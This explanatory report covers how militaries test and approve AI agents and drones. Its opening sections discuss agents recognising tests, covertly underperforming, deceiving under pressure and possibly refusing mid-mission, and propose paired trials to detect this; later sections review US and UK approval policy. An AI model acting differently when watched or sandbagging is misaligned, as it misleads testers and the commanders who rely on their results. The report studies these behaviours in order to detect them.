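The officers in such a trial usually know that it is a trial. A language model may also be able to detect this from the material testers give it, such as a made-up country, a document headed "exercise" or an unusually tidy set of reports. If it then behaves better than it would in service, the test result is too favourable. A model may also covertly perform below its ability.

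Whether an agent recognises that it is being tested matters most when testers check if it obeys its rules, and covert underperformance when they try to find the limit of what it can do. Suppose testers ask an agent to get round the software check that protects the reserve company, and it fails 50 times. Those failures are some evidence that the check is secure, but only if the agent was trying.

Richard and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2026), who found that in benchmark tests many frontier models broke constraints or engaged in multi-step deception when the task put them under pressure to achieve a result. Newer generations were not reliably safer. These results make it unwise to assume that an agent will always behave openly, but they do not measure how often a model recognises a test or holds back in one, and the benchmarks did not include a headquarters or an enemy.

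The Pentagon has also worried that a model might learn during a mission what its users were trying to do and stop working. Michael raised this risk during the dispute with Anthropic, according to Defense One, but did not report that it had happened. Anthropic's executives replied that they limited the use of their model because models are unpredictable. A test would be a poor way to rule out this behaviour if the model recognised that it was being tested.

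The rule of three is also unreliable when an agent can recognise tests. Suppose an agent obeyed its rules in all of 300 trials, but recognised 270 of them as tests and would have obeyed in those however it behaves in real use. Only the other 30 are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. The testers don't know which 30 they were. Running 3,000 more trials would not help if the agent recognised them all.

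Testers can check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same tasks in two forms. One set has obvious signs of an exercise, and the other has realistic names, untidy reports and the usual interruptions. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 2 of 100 tasks in the first set and 11 of 100 in the second. If the agent treated both sets alike, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. If there is no gap, the agent has not reacted to those signs, but it might still react to others, or it might have recognised both sets as tests.

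An AI agent has more difficulty telling a test from real service when the test uses inputs from real operations. A centre can run such a test on the frozen copy it keeps for measuring drift, as long as the copy's replies go to the testers and cannot lead to an order. The agent may still notice that a database has stopped responding or that nobody acts on its proposals. It is useful to testers if the agent's written reasoning mentions a test, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

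Testers can look for covert underperformance by disguising the purpose of a task. They might give an agent the same 100 routing problems twice, presented once as civilian deliveries and once as a test of whether the agent is capable enough to need tighter controls. If it solves 80 in the first form and 50 in the second, the second score understates its ability. Differences in wording could explain part of the gap, so the centre should try several versions of each form.

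Evidence about a separate software check is less vulnerable to an agent that behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. A program that blocks any order to move the reserve that an officer has not approved will do so whatever the agent believes. The centre can test the program with its own commands, and it should also look for another tool through which the agent could send the same order.

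## How test results enter the decision to field a system

The people who test a drone or an AI agent rarely decide whether to field it. They report to other officials, who can field the system, limit its use, send it back or disregard the findings. How easily those officials can skip a test depends partly on whether law or ministry policy requires it. A ministry's leaders can waive its own policy, but only the legislature can change the law.

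### From the test centre to the platoon

Suppose a test centre reports on version three of the reconnaissance drone's detector. The programme office writes a reply, perhaps arguing that version four will find more vehicles under trees. The decision authority then considers the report and the reply.

An approval can come with conditions. The authority could allow the drone only over open country, require a second observer to confirm a target before artillery fires, or limit the approval to version three. It could also order 60 more trials in smoke at night and then decide again. The units involved must be able to follow each condition. A ban on flying over forest is impractical for a platoon whose road runs through one, and scouts cannot follow a limit that appears only in an annex they never receive.

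The authority also accepts the remaining risk, although the scouts, the gun crews and any civilians on the road will bear it. The approval should therefore describe the risk in terms a commander can use, such as "finds about half of the trucks beside trees in low sun". A commander could not work out from a label such as "medium risk" when to send a foot patrol.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

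The Pentagon has more specific rules for weapons that choose their own targets, set out in DoD Directive 3000.09 of January 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

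Three officials normally have to approve such a weapon before it is fielded: the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify that testers assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that lawyers reviewed it. The tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

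None of the three approving officials is a tester. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, evaluates the weapons it oversees and has a representative in the working group that advises these officials, but they can approve a weapon without the office's consent. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" and for failures at "acceptable levels" but sets no maximum failure rate, so two officials could read the same test report and reach different decisions.

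The directive gives conditions some force by requiring commanders to use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval. It also requires a new review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them.

Some weapons need testing but no senior review, mainly semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Certain defences against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt from review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles.

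The directive does not cover unarmed platforms such as the scout drone, even though artillery may fire at what the drone reports. If the army added a small bomb and an operator chose each truck to attack, the testing rules would apply. If the drone chose the trucks itself, it would also need the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would make it harder to avoid a review by putting the software and the bomb on different machines.

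The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's chapter on testing, which applies whichever purchasing route a programme takes. But after a waiver, the three officials no longer have to confirm that the testing was adequate.

Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason and expected duration. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a legal analysis of the annual defence acts, suggest also requiring notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected.

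It is hard to tell how much the senior review has influenced decisions. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. This could mean that no proposed weapon met the criteria for review or that the ones that did received waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

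### Waivers under the January 2026 strategy

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. The strategy also called for adopting frontier models within 30 days of their release and left the method to later guidance.

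Much of what makes a test informative is non-statutory. The requirement for independent test data, for example, comes from a Pentagon manual. The board could presumably waive it for a model that has to be in service within the month, and the testers might then have to rely on the supplier's own scores. The following table compares the main requirements:

| Requirement | Source | Who can set it aside |
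|---|---|---|
| The largest programmes complete operational testing before full production | Statute | Congress |
| The Pentagon tells Congress about waivers for autonomous weapons | 2026 defence act | Congress |
| The Pentagon assesses its major AI systems | 2026 defence act | Congress |
| Three officials approve an autonomous weapon before fielding | Directive 3000.09 | Deputy secretary, for urgent need |
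| Autonomous weapons go through realistic testing | Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon, by rewriting the directive, and possibly the board |
| Testers use independent data | Pentagon manual | The board |

A statute may guarantee only that a test takes place. The defence secretary can still order full production of a weapon after an unfavourable report. Section 1507 of the 2026 act also protects some testers by requiring the secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

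### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in national security. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure, through testing and other measures, that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week that the deadline was near. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update since, so the 2023 version seems to remain the public policy.

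The memorandum gave the defence secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. White House officials review the methods before any publication, so the lack of a public document does not show that the agencies missed the deadline. The memorandum also calls for plans to include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

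One clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows about the change and approves it. This could help test centres directly, because a contract that enforces the rule would stop a supplier from quietly replacing the model that the centre tested. The clause does not require a new test when the government approves a change.

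Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. This is partly unfair, because the memorandum does say who must write the test methods. But it does not say who will run the tests or pay for them, and test methods have little effect if no one uses them. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the 30-day rule to the memorandum, which calls only for adoption "without delay".

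### JSP 936 in the UK

The UK Ministry of Defence sets requirements for dependable AI in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, and it bases assessments in its AI Model Arena on defence requirements such as these. It therefore applies its criteria early, when it is choosing which models to investigate further. The senior reviews in the US directive come before formal development and again before fielding.

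The British policy also applies to systems that the US directive leaves out. A detector for an unarmed scout drone could go through the Arena, but Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed drones. However, the directive names the officials who must approve a weapon and the one who can waive their review. The ministry's announcement of the Arena does not name anyone who can overrule a poor result or who accepts the remaining risk.

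On the published evidence, this makes it easier to hold someone responsible for fielding an American autonomous weapon than for fielding a model tested in the Arena. Neither policy is a statute, so each ministry can revise its own.

### Section 1533 and its deadlines

Congress took a step towards a common standard in section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the defence secretary to set up a team from across the department to write a framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and a time limit on each validation. It must also explain how the Pentagon can use other agencies' assessments, which could save repeated work.

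| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team | No public confirmation found |
| 1 January 2027 | Name lead organisations for different uses of AI | Not yet due |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete the framework | Not yet due |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems | Not yet due |

The Pentagon has to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each step, but it does not have to tell the public. The committees may therefore know whether it met the June deadline.

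The timetable fits poorly with the January strategy. Under the 30-day target, a model released in early December 2026 should be in use by early January 2027, five months before the framework is due and almost a year before the Pentagon must finish its assessments. Basumallik and colleagues warn that such long deadlines could undermine the team's purpose, though they accept that the task is difficult and that Congress sometimes gives agencies too little time.

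The law also counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A scout drone issued to 100 platoons, with four trained users in each, would have only 400 users. An agent that proposes targets to 30 senior officers would also fall below the threshold, however serious its errors. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about powerful systems with few users, and suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess such systems.

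The team's independence is open to question because the law puts the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in charge, and that officer's organisation also runs the Maven Smart System. The team's stated purpose includes enabling rapid development and procurement as well as evaluation. Its members will know the systems well, but some will write the standards for their own products.

### The renamed AI office

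In autumn 2026 the Pentagon renamed that organisation the Super Intelligence Office, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The office's head, Cameron Stanley, promised that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). The order does not change existing law, so the duties in section 1533 still apply.

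Stanley's assurance did not mention the assessment team specifically. By late November the office's website named only Stanley and a deputy, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty. This makes it harder for a test centre to find out who should receive an unfavourable report on Maven, and for Congress to find out who acted on it, but it does not show that assessment work has stopped.

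### Bills before Congress

The 2027 defence bill could make some of the testing policy harder to waive. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House committee's draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end the use of force. These procedures would help show who had accepted the risk of using a particular weapon.

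The Senate committee's draft set more detailed minimum standards, according to Basumallik and colleagues. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the draft would put some of the directive's testing rules into law. The Barrier Removal Board could not then waive those rules. The draft did not directly address the deputy secretary's existing power to waive the senior review.

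On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the bill, which was not yet law (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues had cautioned that the final wording on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from the drafts, so the summer versions show only what each committee wanted.

A separate Senate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, concerns the companies that supply frontier models. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed it in October 2026. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), it would cover AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. They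 would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

A test centre could use such reports to decide when to repeat its tests. If a supplier disclosed that its model had evaded a safeguard, for example, the centre could test the headquarters agent in the same situation. But the bill relies on what suppliers discover and choose to treat as material, so it would not replace independent testing. The maker of a small drone's detector would probably fall below the $100 million threshold.

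### The argument over speed

The Pentagon's leaders regard delay as a risk in itself. Hegseth's January AI strategy memorandum said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The presidential memorandum adds that rivals kept deploying AI while bureaucracy slowed American adoption and left the forces dependent on single suppliers. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast ..." (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

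The threat changes quickly. If an enemy alters its jamming every few weeks, the results of a six-month test may be accurate only for conditions that no longer exist. Soldiers also keep using their existing equipment while they wait for the result. If scouts with binoculars report 40 of every 100 columns correctly and scouts with the unfinished drone report 55, then at 100 columns a month, the commander receives 15 fewer correct reports for each month of delay.

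To move faster, the Pentagon wants to bring its scattered drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials will ask Congress to give the command powers over acquisition. If Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate existing powers. A command that both buys and uses drones could act on a test report within days. But it would also be judging its own purchases, so the testers would need a way to report to someone outside it.

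Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they object that the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity to evaluate AI at the same pace. The number of companies approved to supply frontier models for its most highly classified networks rose from one to eight, without a matching increase in test facilities, staff or legal support. They argue that hurried evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then stop using it.

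Some of their evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark tested earlier models on general knowledge, so its results do not give an error rate for a current model that summarises scouts' reports. The results are better evidence that reliability varies greatly between tasks, which is a reason to test each military use separately.

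They also point out that the Pentagon missed its July deadline to demonstrate its priority AI projects and had said nothing about their status by August. This shows that removing rules does not by itself produce working systems, though the delay could have had causes unrelated to testing.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a different danger in a letter about the planned update to Directive 3000.09. The letter asked how the Pentagon would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire. Gallego warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system to trigger an incident, because the host country could then restrict American bases or flights. Even a single error could therefore benefit an enemy.

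Fast fielding has had mixed results. One Ukrainian unit found that Helsing's HF-1 attack drone improved after feedback from the front, but Ukraine held off on ordering more of its HX-2 drones after early setbacks. In both cases crews could usually see a failure on the day it happened, so the company had known failures to fix.

Maven is the largest test of the argument. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. This is strong evidence that staff used the system heavily, and it counts against the idea that operators will bypass a model adopted in haste. The count does not show how many of the targets were correct. An error in a target list is also harder to see than a drone missing a truck, because a strike may destroy a listed building whether or not it was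 a military objective.

The number of targets also affects how often a rare error occurs. Suppose a system proposes a civilian building as a target once in every 1,000 proposals, and the errors are independent. A test of 300 proposals has a 74 per cent chance of finding none. At 1,000 proposals a day, the system would make this error once a day on average. Its users would discover the error sooner than the testers, but only if someone checked the proposals against reliable information, and they might not discover it until after a strike.

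Field use is therefore a good test for faults that crews notice, that do limited harm and that engineers can repair quickly. The directive already calls for testers to confirm that autonomous weapons can be reprogrammed fast, so the ability to correct faults found in use is also something to test before fielding. The case for testing first is much stronger for faults that are hidden or irreversible, such as a wrong target in a long list.

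The army could give version three of the scout drone to three platoons for use over open country while the centre continues its trials. The platoons would get help sooner, and the developer would get recordings from real missions. If each platoon saw two columns a day, the army would have about 180 cases after a month. To count the missed columns too, it would need another sensor watching some of the same roads.
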